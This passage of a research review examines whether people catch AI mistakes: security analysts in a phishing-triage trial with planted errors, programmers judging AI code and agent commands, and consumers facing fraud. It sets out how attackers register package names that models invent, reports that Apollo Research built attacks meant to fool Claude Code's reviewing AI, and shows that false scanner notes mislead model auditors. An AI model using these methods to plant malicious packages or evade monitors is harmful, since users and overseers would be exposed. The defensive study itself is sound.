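The AI should also be wrong some of the time, so that the trial can measure overreliance. The analysis should account for everyone assigned to a group, including those who leave, because people who quit may differ from those who stay. In the news study, 38 of the 105 recruits dropped out or failed attention checks.

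A test one or two weeks after practice would not be enough, and Trattner recommends later tests when the concern is repeated use. To measure lasting change, researchers would need people to use the AI for perhaps a year, with tests every few months and a last one several weeks after they lose access to it. The hard part would be keeping the comparison groups away from chatbots for that long. Employers could help by giving a new tool to randomly chosen staff first, and the researchers could record how much AI everyone used.

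Such a trial would need far fewer people if each person judged more claims. Suppose people average 70% correct and their true abilities have a standard deviation of ten points. With 20 claims each, about 130 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between groups. With four claims each, as in the news study, the trial would need about 390 per group. Detecting a two-point difference would take about 800 per group even with 20 claims each. These are minimums, because they ignore dropouts and differences between claims.

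The trial would also have to measure the habit of checking, which none of the long studies has done. Trattner proposes recording people's searches and the sources they open, but people who know they are taking a test will probably check more than usual. Participants could agree at the start to receive a few fake bank messages at unannounced times during the year. The researchers would count how many people called the number on their bank card before doing anything else.

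## Do security analysts catch the attacks that AI misses?

Analysts in a security operations center (SOC) watch an organization's systems and investigate possible attacks. Software alerts them to odd activity, such as one account logging in from two continents within an hour, and employees forward them emails they don't trust. Junior analysts usually do the triage, deciding which items need investigation.

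Most alerts are harmless. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from one large security operations center where only about 0.01% of daily alerts came from true attacks. At 50 seconds per alert, an analyst there would work for about 139 hours per attack. Analysts cope by silencing whole classes of alerts, skimming by severity, and relying too heavily on their tools' scores.

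Analysts were relying on machines long before chatbots arrived. Tilbury and Flowerday (2024) reviewed 48 articles for *Automation Bias and Complacency in Security Operation Centers* and warn that more automation makes automation bias more likely.

An AI that does triage can flag a harmless item as an attack (a false positive), which usually takes up a few minutes of an analyst's time, or label a real attack as harmless (a false negative), which can let an intruder in. Human review protects an organization against false negatives only if the reviewers catch them.

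### A trial with planted mistakes

Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested whether they do. The agent is a Microsoft product for sorting emails that employees have reported as possible phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or opening harmful files). It gives each email a verdict and a short explanation. Bono, who works at Microsoft, recruited 167 security analysts from outside the company. Each of them judged 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported, with access to screenshots, links and attachments. Chance decided how they worked:

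- 52 analysts had no AI and got the emails in random order.
- 56 analysts saw the AI's verdicts and explanations, and got the emails it called malicious first.
- 59 analysts got the emails in the same AI-sorted order, but saw no verdicts and didn't know that an AI was involved.

The AI had judged all 93 emails in Bono's collection correctly, so Bono had to plant the mistakes. Bono changed the AI's verdict on real attacks to "harmless" and attached a generic explanation from a similar harmless email. Some harmless emails got a false "malicious" verdict in the same way. Each analyst's 25 emails included five attacks. The AI was wrong about one attack and one harmless email, so it caught 80% of attacks, close to the rate Microsoft had measured on larger samples. Analysts who saw the verdicts also learned that 80% of the "malicious" ones and 95% of the "harmless" ones were right.

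| | With the AI's verdicts | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Missed attacks that the AI had caught | 12% | 18% |
| Missed attacks that the AI had called harmless | 46% | 17% |
| Flagged harmless emails that the AI had also called harmless | 14% | 35% |
| Flagged harmless emails that the AI had called malicious | 54% | 48% |

Analysts who saw the AI's verdicts missed 46% of the attacks it had called harmless (about 26 of 56 analysts), while analysts without AI missed 17% (about nine of 52). Because each analyst saw only one such attack, the true increase could be anywhere from about 12 to 46 percentage points, but chance is very unlikely to explain all of it.

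The two groups did not differ detectably on the AI's false alarms. Bono concludes that analysts with AI were not rubber-stamping its "malicious" verdicts, and notes that they spent 53% more time on malicious emails than analysts without AI. That conclusion is plausible, but the trial can't rule out a sizable effect. Each analyst saw only one false alarm, and an increase of 20 points would fit the data. Almost half of the analysts without AI also flagged these emails, so the emails probably looked suspicious anyway.

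The AI's harmless verdicts also prevented many false alarms. Analysts without AI flagged 35% of the ordinary harmless emails, while those who saw the verdicts flagged only 14%. On emails the AI labeled harmless, discernment (the share of attacks flagged minus the share of harmless emails flagged) was 83 − 35 = 48 points without AI and 54 − 14 = 40 points with it. The trial is too small to show whether that eight-point drop is real. The harmless verdicts seem mainly to have made analysts demand more evidence before flagging an email.

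That was a reasonable response to what Bono had told them. Analysts earned four points for spotting an attack and one for recognizing a harmless email, and their pay depended on both their points and their speed. Someone who accepted all 20 harmless verdicts without opening any of the emails would have earned 19 of the 23 points available for those emails, in almost no time. Real SOCs also reward speed, though less openly.

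The order of the emails may explain part of the gap in missed attacks. Analysts who saw the verdicts came across the AI's missed attack somewhere in a run of 19 harmless emails, which could dull anyone's attention. Analysts without AI came across it at a random point among all 25. Results from the analysts who got the sorted emails without verdicts could show how much the order mattered, but Bono doesn't report how many of the planted attacks they missed.

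### Where the 6.5-fold gain comes from

Everyone in the trial judged all 25 emails, averaging 50.5 seconds per email with the AI's verdicts and 56.9 seconds without AI, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The trial's best-known result, that analysts with the AI found up to 6.5 times as many attacks per minute, does not reflect how anyone in the trial worked.

Bono calculated the gain for a different arrangement, used in Microsoft's product, in which the software closes every email the AI labels harmless and analysts see only the rest. Skipping the closed emails accounts for 83% of the gain, and seeing the AI's verdicts and explanations accounts for the other 17%. The 6.5-fold gain is also for an AI that makes no mistakes. With the AI that finds 80% of attacks, the gain is 5.0-fold, and it falls to 3.1-fold if 20% of the emails are attacks instead of 12%.

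Analysts can find more attacks per minute but fewer attacks overall. With the 80% AI and automatic closing, they would find 70% of all attacks, compared with 79% for analysts without AI. After adjusting for experience, Bono estimates the loss at four percentage points. Because that loss is not statistically significant, Bono concludes that the faster work does not reduce protection.

The data don't support that conclusion. The paper's aim was to test whether the share of attacks found with AI would stay close to the manual rate, for example within three points either way. The estimated loss is larger than that, and the true effect could be anything from a loss of about 16 points to a gain of about eight. Analysts would find more attacks with an AI that made no mistakes than without it, but overreliance would not be a concern in that case.

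### What rechecking would find in 1,000 emails

Bono argues that analysts gain little from checking emails the AI has cleared, because they will probably agree with it. Readers can test this claim against the trial's figures.

Suppose employees report 1,000 emails, of which 120 are attacks. An AI that finds 80% of the attacks flags 96 and clears the other 24. If 80% of its warnings are right, it flags 120 emails in total and clears the other 880.

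| What happens to the 880 cleared emails | Attacks lost among them | Reading time | Harmless emails that analysts flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software closes them | 24 | None | 0 |
| Analysts recheck them and see the AI's verdict | 11 | 12 hours | 120 |
| Analysts recheck them as well as analysts without AI did | 4 | 14 hours | 300 |

(Whatever happens to the cleared emails, analysts also wrongly dismiss about 12 of the 96 attacks that the AI flagged.)

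If analysts rechecked emails with the AI's verdict in view, they would catch 13 of the 24 attacks it missed, which is a meaningful benefit. Analysts usually agree with the AI when it calls an email harmless, mainly because it is usually right. When it was wrong, they disagreed with it slightly more than half the time.

Bono's argument about time is stronger. Analysts would spend almost an hour reading unflagged emails for each attack they found that the AI had missed, compared with about two minutes per attack in the flagged emails and about ten without any AI. Rechecking everything would therefore use up nearly all the time the AI had saved. These analysts would find about as many attacks as analysts with no AI, and the main remaining benefit would be fewer false alarms (about 130 instead of 310).

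The 120 false alarms also take time to clear up. At ten minutes each, a figure invented for this example, they add 20 hours. Rechecking then takes about 32 hours to catch 13 attacks, or about two and a half hours per attack. It is worth doing if a missed attack costs the organization more, on average, than that much staff time.

The trial didn't measure that harm, which is hard to estimate. Cleaning up after one stolen password can take days. But the person who reported each of these emails found it suspicious, so they probably haven't clicked on anything. The danger is greater if the SOC replies that the email is safe, or if colleagues received the same message and didn't report it.

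Hiding the AI's verdict during the recheck might catch another seven attacks but add 180 false alarms. On the same assumptions, each of those seven would take about four and a half hours to catch. Even this may be optimistic, because the planted misses were emails that the AI had recognized as attacks. The attacks that really fool an AI are probably better disguised, so people would miss more of them too. Attacks would also make up less than 3% of the cleared emails, compared with 20% in the trial, and people tend to overlook things they rarely see.

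Bono's advice gets better as the AI improves. If the AI found 98% of attacks, it would clear only two or three of the 120 attacks, and analysts would read for more than nine hours to catch one. The advice is better still for alerts from software, where attacks are much rarer than among reported emails. At the rate that Ndichu and colleagues cite, an AI that finds 80% of attacks would miss one attack in every 50,000 alerts. Analysts would need about 700 hours to recheck that many alerts, and would have a roughly even chance of finding the missed attack.

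A SOC also doesn't have to treat all cleared emails alike. *Humans and Automation*, another review, suggests automating more where a process is well defined and the threat is less severe, and leaving ambiguous cases to analysts. For example, software could close the newsletters while a person rechecks any email that asks the finance department for a payment.

Analysts may dislike sharing a task with AI. In *Human-Automation Preferences in Security Operations Centers* (Tilbury and Flowerday, 2025), 720 analysts favored either handling a task entirely themselves or automating it completely, with little interest in anything in between. Automatic closing fits that preference better than rechecking with the verdict on the screen, the setup in which analysts in Bono's trial missed so many attacks.

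Microsoft sells the product that Bono tested, which is a reason for caution about the 6.5-fold gain. The 46% is less suspect, since a company has little motive to exaggerate how often its customers will miss attacks. A larger uncertainty is how the results would change over time, because analysts used the AI only once, for 25 emails. After six months they might trust it more and miss more attacks, or they might have learned which emails it gets wrong.

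### What analysts ask AI

In *LLMs in the SOC*, Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025) studied 3,090 questions that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire asked GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. The analysts had volunteered to try the model and could use it however they liked, as long as they didn't give it confidential data.

About 31% of the questions were about commands, which are typed instructions to a computer. An analyst who finds an unfamiliar command in a log might paste it in and ask what it does. Another 22% were requests to write or improve text, such as an incident report, and 11% were about code. Analysts asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious, in only about 4% of the questions.

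Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts use AI to understand evidence and make the decisions themselves. This suggests less risk of overreliance than in Bono's trial, where every email came with a verdict. But analysts can rely on an explanation as much as on a verdict. GPT-4's answers about commands often included the command's probable purpose and anything suspicious about it. Suppose an analyst asks what a command does, and the AI wrongly describes it as part of a routine software update. If she closes the alert because of that description, she has based her own decision on the AI's mistake.

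The logs can't show how often this happened, because the researchers measured neither whether GPT-4's answers were right nor whether analysts checked them. Some analysts did notice mistakes. One stopped using the model after two wrong answers in a row, and two others kept using it despite apparent errors.

The 4% may also be due more to the tool than to the analysts. GPT-4 had no access to eSentire's systems, and the ban on confidential data would have made it hard to ask about a whole incident. Analysts also had to open a separate website and type a question, whereas Microsoft's agent gives them a verdict without being asked.

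*Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* (Nath, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split in 892 Reddit posts about AI in security work, written between December 2022 and September 2025. Posters mostly discussed general chatbots for tasks like writing scripts and reports, where they keep control and can check the result more easily. AI products built for security came up more often for automated triage and response. Posters complained about how much work it took to verify AI output, and few described giving AI full control. The researchers couldn't confirm that the posters worked in security, and people who post about AI may not be typical of security workers.

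### Routine and hard security questions

Pekaric, Zech and Mattson (2025), in *LLMs in Cybersecurity*, report that AI helped with routine security tasks but sometimes misled people on hard ones. They gave the same six tasks to two groups of master's students with security backgrounds. Eleven students worked without AI, and ten could use any chatbot they liked.

In a phishing quiz, students with and without AI differed most clearly on a harmless message. Only 18% of those without AI recognized it as harmless, compared with 88% of those with AI. This fits Bono's trial, in which analysts without AI flagged a third of the ordinary harmless emails. People looking for attacks mistake too many harmless messages for them, and a chatbot can correct that.

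One hard task was to match defenses to threats. Students with AI did better on some pairs, but they often chose redundancy (keeping spare systems) against attacks where it offers little protection. Several also got a later question wrong, where the right answer was to share threat information with other organizations. They did well on other hard questions.

This is thin evidence that AI misleads people on hard problems. The researchers did not randomly assign students to the groups, and with so few people, two or three wrong answers can look like a pattern. Students with access to AI also didn't always use it, so it may have played no part in some of their mistakes.

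Pekaric and colleagues also suggest that AI helps resilient people more, because students with higher scores on a resilience questionnaire did much better in the AI group. But those ten students had nearly identical scores, typically within about a point of each other on a scale from 6 to 30. We probably can't infer much about how someone thinks from a difference that small.

### What practitioners worry about

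Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 people from 17 organizations about AI in their security operations centers (SOCs) for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*. The interviews averaged 79 minutes and included analysts, engineers, managers and people who test defenses by attacking them. Participants rated five risks: made-up answers, bias, models going out of date, data leaks and over-reliance. Over-reliance got the highest rating in almost every interview.

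The main reason was missed attacks. SOC staff have complained about false positives for years, but several now worry more about attacks an AI might let through. "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks," one security chief said. Some expected AI to fail particularly on new kinds of attack, because it has never seen examples of them.

Most described human review of AI output as normal practice, but a few admitted that they didn't always do it. They blamed time pressure, tiredness, growing familiarity with the tool, and feeling less responsible for a decision shared with a machine. One manager, who had not seen this happen, predicted that people might skip a review because the AI works well and skipping is easier, then skip another, until the AI was making the decisions without anyone having agreed to that. This prediction matches the cost-benefit account of checking, in which each skipped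 review makes sense on its own.

These interviews are better evidence of what practitioners fear than of what happens. The researchers put over-reliance on the list, though participants had raised related concerns before seeing it. Participants may also have overstated how carefully they check.

A majority wanted AI to err on the side of false positives, so that a person decides doubtful cases. Bono's figures give some support to this preference. Analysts missed 12% of the attacks that the AI flagged and 46% of those it cleared. If software closes the cleared emails, analysts miss all the attacks among them. Flagging an attack instead of clearing it therefore makes it much more likely that someone will stop it.

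Suppose the SOC with 1,000 emails lets software close whatever the AI clears, and its engineers make the AI more cautious, so that it flags 240 emails instead of 120 and finds 90% of attacks instead of 80%. The SOC would miss about 25 attacks instead of 36. If analysts fell for false alarms as often as they did in the trial, and each one they fell for took ten minutes to clear up, the extra work would take a little over an hour per additional attack caught. Rechecking everything the AI clears would take more than twice as long per additional attack. The numbers for the more cautious AI are invented, and a real one might need many more false alarms to find the same attacks.

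Analysts might also stop taking the warnings seriously. More than half of this AI's warnings would be false, and false alarms wore analysts out in the first place. One manager's AI kept flagging the company's nightly backups as data theft, because large encrypted transfers at night look like theft to anyone who doesn't know the schedule. In their 2024 review, Tilbury and Flowerday recommend the opposite priority. They want tools to compete on low false positive rates because analysts already have too many alerts. They agree that SOCs can't tolerate missed attacks, but a given AI can usually reduce one kind of error only by making more of the other.

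The same review recommends telling analysts how reliable a tool is. Bono did this, and analysts still missed nearly half of the attacks that the AI had cleared. Knowing that 95% of "harmless" verdicts are right doesn't help analysts find the 5% that are wrong, and it gives them a good reason to stop checking.

### How junior analysts learn

Organizations are most tempted to use AI where they lack experienced staff. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025) notes that demand for security experts is growing faster than supply, so many organizations depend on less experienced people. EURECOM's *decompiling the synergy how humans and ai team up in reverse engineering* (2025) summarizes a study of people working out what a program does without its original source code. With AI, novices understood programs about as well as experts did. But checking the AI's output took expertise, and the study rated finding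 security flaws as the worst use of AI because false positives hurt both trust and performance.

Some of the people Thurner and colleagues interviewed thought that AI was most useful to juniors but that only experts could reliably spot its mistakes.

Others were pleased with how AI had helped with training. One company's security chief said new staff learn the job much faster now that the company uses AI to write their lessons and tests. An engineer elsewhere was glad that juniors now ask an AI instead of senior colleagues, who have more time for important work. The juniors presumably get quicker answers, but the seniors may no longer hear what the juniors have misunderstood.

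An analyst in the same study expected skills to fade as people get used to AI, and asked, "How many people can still read a conventional map nowadays?" The worry was about a generation that has never worked without AI and so would fail to learn the skills, rather than lose them. Junior analysts have traditionally learned what normal looks like by triaging thousands of harmless alerts. Many of the Reddit posters whom Nath and colleagues studied expected AI to reduce these repetitive entry-level jobs, while experienced people would still handle the harder work and oversee the AI.

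It is not known whether any of this has weakened analysts' skills. Malamas and Koutras note in *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences* that few studies have yet examined trust in AI within security operations. Bono tested analysts in a single session and never took the AI away from those who had used it. Singh and colleagues followed analysts for ten months but looked only at their exchanges with GPT-4. Neither study measured whether analysts' own judgment changed as they used AI, and interviews can't show whether it did.

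Even if experienced analysts keep their skills, a SOC will eventually need new analysts. An engineer in the study by Thurner and colleagues said that experienced colleagues cross-check the AI's output by hand. Those colleagues probably learned triage before AI could do it for them, much as the first operators of the automated plants Bainbridge described had once run them by hand.

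## Do programmers check the code and commands that AI gives them?

A programmer who accepts a flaw in a login page can do more harm than a security analyst who misjudges an email. The analyst may let one attack through, but everyone who installs the login page gets the flaw, and an attacker who finds it can use it against all of them. AI now writes much of this code. It produced about half of the new code at Google by early 2026, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026). Anthropic reports that the share of projects on the code-sharing site GitHub with signs of coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025.

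In one way, code is easier to check than most chatbot answers, because a programmer can run it. But a normal run shows only that the program works, not that it is secure. A login page that works for every customer with the right password can also let in an attacker who types a command into the password box.

### Experiments with and without an assistant

*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) describes an early experiment in which 47 people, most of them students, were given five short programming tasks. The researchers randomly assigned 33 to use an assistant built on Codex, an early OpenAI coding model, and 14 to work without one. Everyone could search the web.

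| Task | Secure answers, with AI | Secure answers, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only | 12% | 29% |
| Add a person to a database | 36% | 50% |

The fifth task, in the language C, showed no clear difference. On all five tasks, people with the assistant rated their answers as more secure, on average, than people without it did. One participant with the assistant took its code for signing messages, added a missing line and wrote tests to check that the code worked. The code passed and the participant submitted it, but it was still insecure.

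The comparison group had only 14 people, so the evidence is weaker than the table suggests. After the researchers accounted for experience and the number of tasks, no single task showed a statistically significant difference, and the overall effect just missed the usual threshold. *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026) describes two other early experiments with less worrying results. In one, students with AI wrote at most 10% more security bugs. In the other, people with AI wrote more secure code on the harder of two tasks.

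Jost and colleagues then ran a larger experiment with a newer model. They hired 159 developers through a freelancing site to build a small website with user accounts and asked them to pay attention to security. A third had no AI, a third had the free version of Google's Gemini, and a third had the paid version. Among the 138 websites that worked, the average security score out of five was 1.81 without AI, 2.07 with free Gemini and 2.26 with paid Gemini. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, but there was no sign that AI made the code less secure.

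Developers without AI also wrote insecure code. 40% of them stored passwords unsafely, compared with about 19% of those using Gemini. In every group, more than 90% of the websites had a flaw that lets a hostile web page send requests as a logged-in visitor.

One developer admitted not knowing enough about security to tell whether Gemini's code was insecure. Accepting the code may still have been a good choice, since developers without security experience averaged 2.68 with paid Gemini and 1.80 without AI. The averages for developers with security experience were closer, at 2.00 and 1.81. But each group had only about 20 inexperienced developers, so the larger gap among them could be due to chance.

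Checking AI code for security mostly means noticing what is missing. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) is a study of 15 professional engineers, based on interviews and observation of their work with AI assistants. The assistants tended to leave out protections unless someone asked for them, and the engineers thought about security more when reviewing code than when writing it. A reviewer can easily overlook a missing protection because every line that is there may be fine. Engineers who learned to program before AI did not reliably do better than those who had always used it.

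### Flaws in the code itself

In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) took 787,562 human-written functions (short units of a program) from open-source projects, had AI models write each one again from its description, and ran scanning tools on both versions. The AI versions were about half as long. In Python and Java, they had more security problems, and more severe ones. In C, the human versions had more of the most severe problems.

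The models in that comparison are no longer the latest, so the researchers also gave 600 tasks to Claude Opus 4.8. The scanners flagged security problems in about a third of its answers. The researchers had picked tasks that tended to produce faulty code, so this is not the model's normal error rate. A scanner's warning also doesn't prove that an attacker could get in.

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, found much smaller differences. They searched GitHub for code with comments such as "generated by ChatGPT" and compared it with older human-written code from the same projects. They think developers use AI carefully on real work, which would mean they remove many flaws before saving the code.

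That is possible, but programmers who credit an AI in a comment may be more careful than those who don't. Mao and colleagues also matched AI code with human code of similar length, which hides any difference caused by AI code being shorter. Neither study recorded whether anyone had reviewed the code, so the gap between their results is only indirect evidence of checking.

Figures without a human comparison are even weaker evidence about the harm from using AI. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a finding that 45% of AI-written code samples failed security tests. The experiment with Gemini suggests that many human programmers would have failed too.

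### Components that don't exist

Programmers rarely write a whole program themselves. They install packages, which are ready-made components from public registries, usually with a one-line command. An AI that writes code often names the packages to install, and sometimes it names one that doesn't exist.

Usually this does little harm. The registry has no package of that name, so the command fails and the programmer notices. It becomes dangerous in four steps:

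1. Someone finds a name that AI models tend to invent.
2. That person publishes a harmful package under the name.
3. A programmer asks an AI for code, and the answer includes the name.
4. The programmer installs the package without looking it up, and the harmful code runs.

Once someone registers a package name that an AI invented, installing it no longer produces the error that would have exposed the AI's mistake. The security researcher Lanyado found that developers installed such packages, according to *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024).

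Spracklen and colleagues (2025) measured how often models invent package names, using 576,000 pieces of code from 16 models released in 2023 and 2024. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same questions to five newer models in April 2026 and later checked the names against the live registries.

| Models | Share of package mentions that were invented |
|---|---|
| Commercial models, 2023–24 (average) | 5.2% |
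| Open-source models, 2023–24 (average) | 21.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (open) | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.0% |

The best open model has caught up with the commercial ones, but the commercial ones have barely improved. The best of the older models already had an error rate of 3.6%. Churilov did not test the strongest models of late 2026 or agents that look up a package before installing it. Such agents could avoid most of these mistakes.

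Few of the package names that AI models invent are later used to spread malware. Churilov collected 2,282 invented names, and about six months later someone had registered 25 of them. At least one of those had contained malware, and researchers may have reserved others to keep attackers out. At least 23 more names that the models suggested had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

A programmer who asks an AI for code 1,000 times would get an invented package name in roughly 20 to 35 answers. If attackers registered about 1% of those names, most such programmers would never encounter a malicious package. But registering a name is free, and an attacker can wait for one careless person among millions to install the package.

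Programmers who check only that a package exists can still install the wrong one. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) tested coding models that run on a user's own computer. Half of the suspect package names that their detector flagged were already in the registry, as low-quality lookalikes of well-known packages. Churilov's rates exclude these lookalikes because they count only names that had no package when the model suggested them. A better check is whether the real project's documentation gives that name.

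### What programmers approve

A coding agent can also edit files, install packages and run commands on the programmer's computer. By default, Anthropic's agent Claude Code used to ask permission before each action.

Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company infers that many people click without reading, and notes that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes. Neither figure shows that users are careless. If 99% of requests are harmless, a careful user will approve 99% of them. Users may also reject a plan because they want something different, rather than because they see danger in it.

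Planting a dangerous command is a better test of whether programmers check. Anthropic had a research company pay 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks, and partway through each session one request showed a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

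Anthropic was arguing for a product that replaces these requests. Testers who had already clicked through 50 requests may have been the fastest clickers, in which case fatigue explains only part of the decline. The testers also had little to lose because they were not working on their own projects. People protecting their own files would probably stop the command more often than the testers, 13.6% of whom did. But the command was meant to be easy to recognize, and about six in seven testers let it through.

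Experienced users give up many of these checks by choice. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let Claude Code run without asking in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. Over the same range of experience, the share of turns in which users interrupted Claude rose from 5% to about 9%. (A turn is a stretch of work between two messages from the user.)

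This could mean that people are growing careless, or that they have switched from approving every step to watching the overall work and stepping in when something looks wrong. Anthropic favors the second reading, and the interruptions support it, because people who had stopped paying attention should interrupt less.

But someone who approves each step can reject it instead of interrupting later, so interruptions were likely to rise somewhat once people stopped approving each step. Many interruptions were also unrelated to catching mistakes. In 32% of them, users supplied missing information or corrections. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in others the user already had what they needed. Users who reach 750 sessions are also unusually keen and may have trusted the agent more from the start.

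So experienced users probably haven't stopped supervising, but nobody has measured whether they catch more harmful actions by watching than by approving each step. The results with planted commands suggest that approving each step catches few harmful actions.

Watching an agent doesn't help if its action finishes before anyone can react. Half of Claude Code's turns last less than about 45 seconds, and interrupting the agent can't restore a deleted database or undo the leak of a password. But Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the agent actions it sampled from its business customers and other developers were irreversible. If software could reliably identify those actions, it would need to ask people about only one action in 125, and they might then read the question.

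### Can a second AI do the checking?

In August 2026 Anthropic handed most of these decisions to a second AI, which is now the default for individual and team plans. It reviews each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 planted commands (89.0%). The testers had caught six of the 116 it let through, so using both checks would have raised the share caught to only 89.6%.

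Attacks designed to fool the second AI are harder to catch. The safety company Apollo Research built some, and the second AI missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

A second AI that checks code can also rely too much on a scanning tool. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) tested this with 916 pairs of functions from real C and C++ programs. Each pair had one function with a known security flaw and its repaired version. In 16,572 audits, eleven setups of AI models from four Chinese companies judged whether functions were safe, usually with notes from a scanning tool.

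The researchers had falsified some of the notes, writing either that the code made a safety check when it didn't (a false assurance) or that a check was missing when it was there (a false alarm). To isolate the effect of the false notes, they compared each result with an audit of the same function with true notes.

The model deepseek-chat found 64% of the flaws with false assurances, down from 75% with true notes. Two other models lost 19 percentage points. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy. They raised deepseek-chat's accuracy on repaired functions from 67% to 79%, apparently because the model looked for the supposedly missing check and found it.

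An AI's false assurances likewise misled the security analysts in Bono's study, but its false alarms had no detectable effect. Unlike an alarm, which gives the reviewer something to look for, an assurance suggests that the work is already done.

Deepseek-chat could refute most false assurances, but it usually didn't unless asked to check them. It disputed false alarms in 80% of its answers and false assurances in only 28%. When Liu and Gao asked it only to test each claim against the code, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances.

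They then tried several ways of getting models to check assurances during an audit. The table shows the share of flaws that models found when the notes contained false assurances.

| Countermeasure | Model | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present assurances as claims to verify (first set of functions) | deepseek-chat | 64% | 82% |
| The same, on new functions | deepseek-chat | 38% | 45% (could be chance) |
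| Test each claim separately first, then show which ones failed | deepseek-chat | 54% | 66% |
| The same | qwen-plus | 78% | 84% (could be chance) |

The first countermeasure looked excellent because Liu and Gao tested it on the same functions they had used to pick it as the best of four. Most of the gain disappeared on new functions. Printing the line of code that contradicted a false note didn't help either. Skitka's students also kept making errors when she told them to verify every prompt.

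The separate test worked better for deepseek-chat, and it did no harm when the notes were true. But it doubles the number of requests to the model, and deepseek-chat still missed a third of the flaws. The practical damage from false assurances is unknown, because Liu and Gao wrote them themselves and did not measure how often real scanning tools produce them. They tested no models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

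Different models can also make the same mistake. All five models that Churilov tested invented the same 104 package names. These made up under 5% of the distinct invented names but about 42% of all mentions of invented names. A programmer who asks a second chatbot for the right package may therefore get the same wrong name and take the agreement as confirmation.

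## Does relying on AI make people easier to defraud?

No study has yet shown that relying on AI makes people easier to defraud, so for now the claim is an inference from other findings. To test it, researchers would have to compare people who rely on chatbots with similar people who don't, and count how many in each group lose money to scams.

Relying on AI might make people easier to defraud by replacing or weakening the habits that stop scams, such as pausing before acting, looking at the address behind a link, calling back on a known number, and asking someone else. A person might ask a chatbot instead of making these checks, accept its reply without testing it, and lose money when the reply is wrong. After enough correct replies, the same person might stop pausing or calling back even when no chatbot is involved.

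The evidence for these steps is uneven. Experiments show that people often accept wrong answers from AI. F-Secure, which sells security software, surveyed 1,500 American and British users for *AI chatbots* (2026), and 35.5% said they rarely or never check replies that sound confident. In some documented cases, an AI's wrong answer led someone to a scammer. But nobody has measured whether chatbot users call their bank less often than they used to, and the four-week news study tested only how people judge headlines.

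### The closest evidence

In the study closest to this question, people interested in getting financial advice from AI were less likely to lose money when fraudsters targeted them. *AI for Financial Advice, Fraud Loss, and the Moderating Effect* (2026) uses a 2024 survey of American adults, of whom 3,689 believed a fraudster had targeted them in the past year and said whether they had lost money. About 45% had. Those interested in AI advice had roughly 40% lower odds of a loss, after adjusting for factors such as income and marital status. If 45% of the uninterested people lost money, about 33% of similar interested people would have.

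This is weak evidence that AI protects anyone. The survey measured interest in AI advice, not use of it, and people who like the idea may be better with computers. The way respondents were selected for the question about losses probably exaggerates the gap too. People who are good at spotting scams notice many failed attempts and report being targeted but losing nothing, while people who are bad at it may notice only the attempt that worked.

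The paper identifies people who want AI advice and overrate their financial knowledge as a high-risk group. More overconfident people lost money more often, but only among those interested in AI advice. Yet the paper's own estimates give people interested in AI advice lower odds of a loss than equally overconfident people who aren't, except at the extreme. For someone who rates their knowledge seven out of seven and gets all seven test questions wrong, the odds are about the same either way. The estimates therefore don't suggest that overconfident people would be safer if they had no interest in AI advice.

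Daily Sabah's *Believing AI content increases risk of online scams* (2026) reports a survey by the payments company Visa, which found that people who believe AI-made fakes are up to five times more likely to fall victim to online fraud. People who mistake a fake advertisement or video for a real one would be expected to lose more money to fakes, and the result has no bearing on people who ask a chatbot for help.

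### A second opinion on a suspicious message

Asking a chatbot about a message is a way to pause and get a second opinion, so it could well prevent fraud. In an experiment in *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, 34 people not chosen for security expertise judged six emails, three of them phishing. They could question an AI assistant about three of the six emails.

People caught 91% of the phishing emails without the assistant and 94% with it. They wrongly flagged about 34% of the legitimate emails without it and 30% with it. Each difference is only about two judgments, so the benefit was modest at best.

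The assistant ran on Llama2-7B, a small model from 2023. On its own, it flagged all three phishing emails but also two of the three legitimate ones. People who used it did better than it did alone, so they weren't just copying its answers.

In 14 cases, people gave up a wrong answer for the assistant's right one. In three cases they gave up a right answer for its wrong one, and in eight they kept a wrong answer although the assistant was right. The count of three is little reassurance, because only about a dozen of the assistant's 138 replies were wrong and could have misled anyone. People were much more likely to follow a reply if it sounded definite.

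The experiment provides little evidence about the most harmful mistake, calling a scam safe, because this assistant mostly erred by calling safe messages scams. It is also weak evidence that AI teaches people to spot phishing, as the paper suggests. People who began with the assistant did better afterward on their own, but people who began on their own also improved, and practice could explain both improvements.

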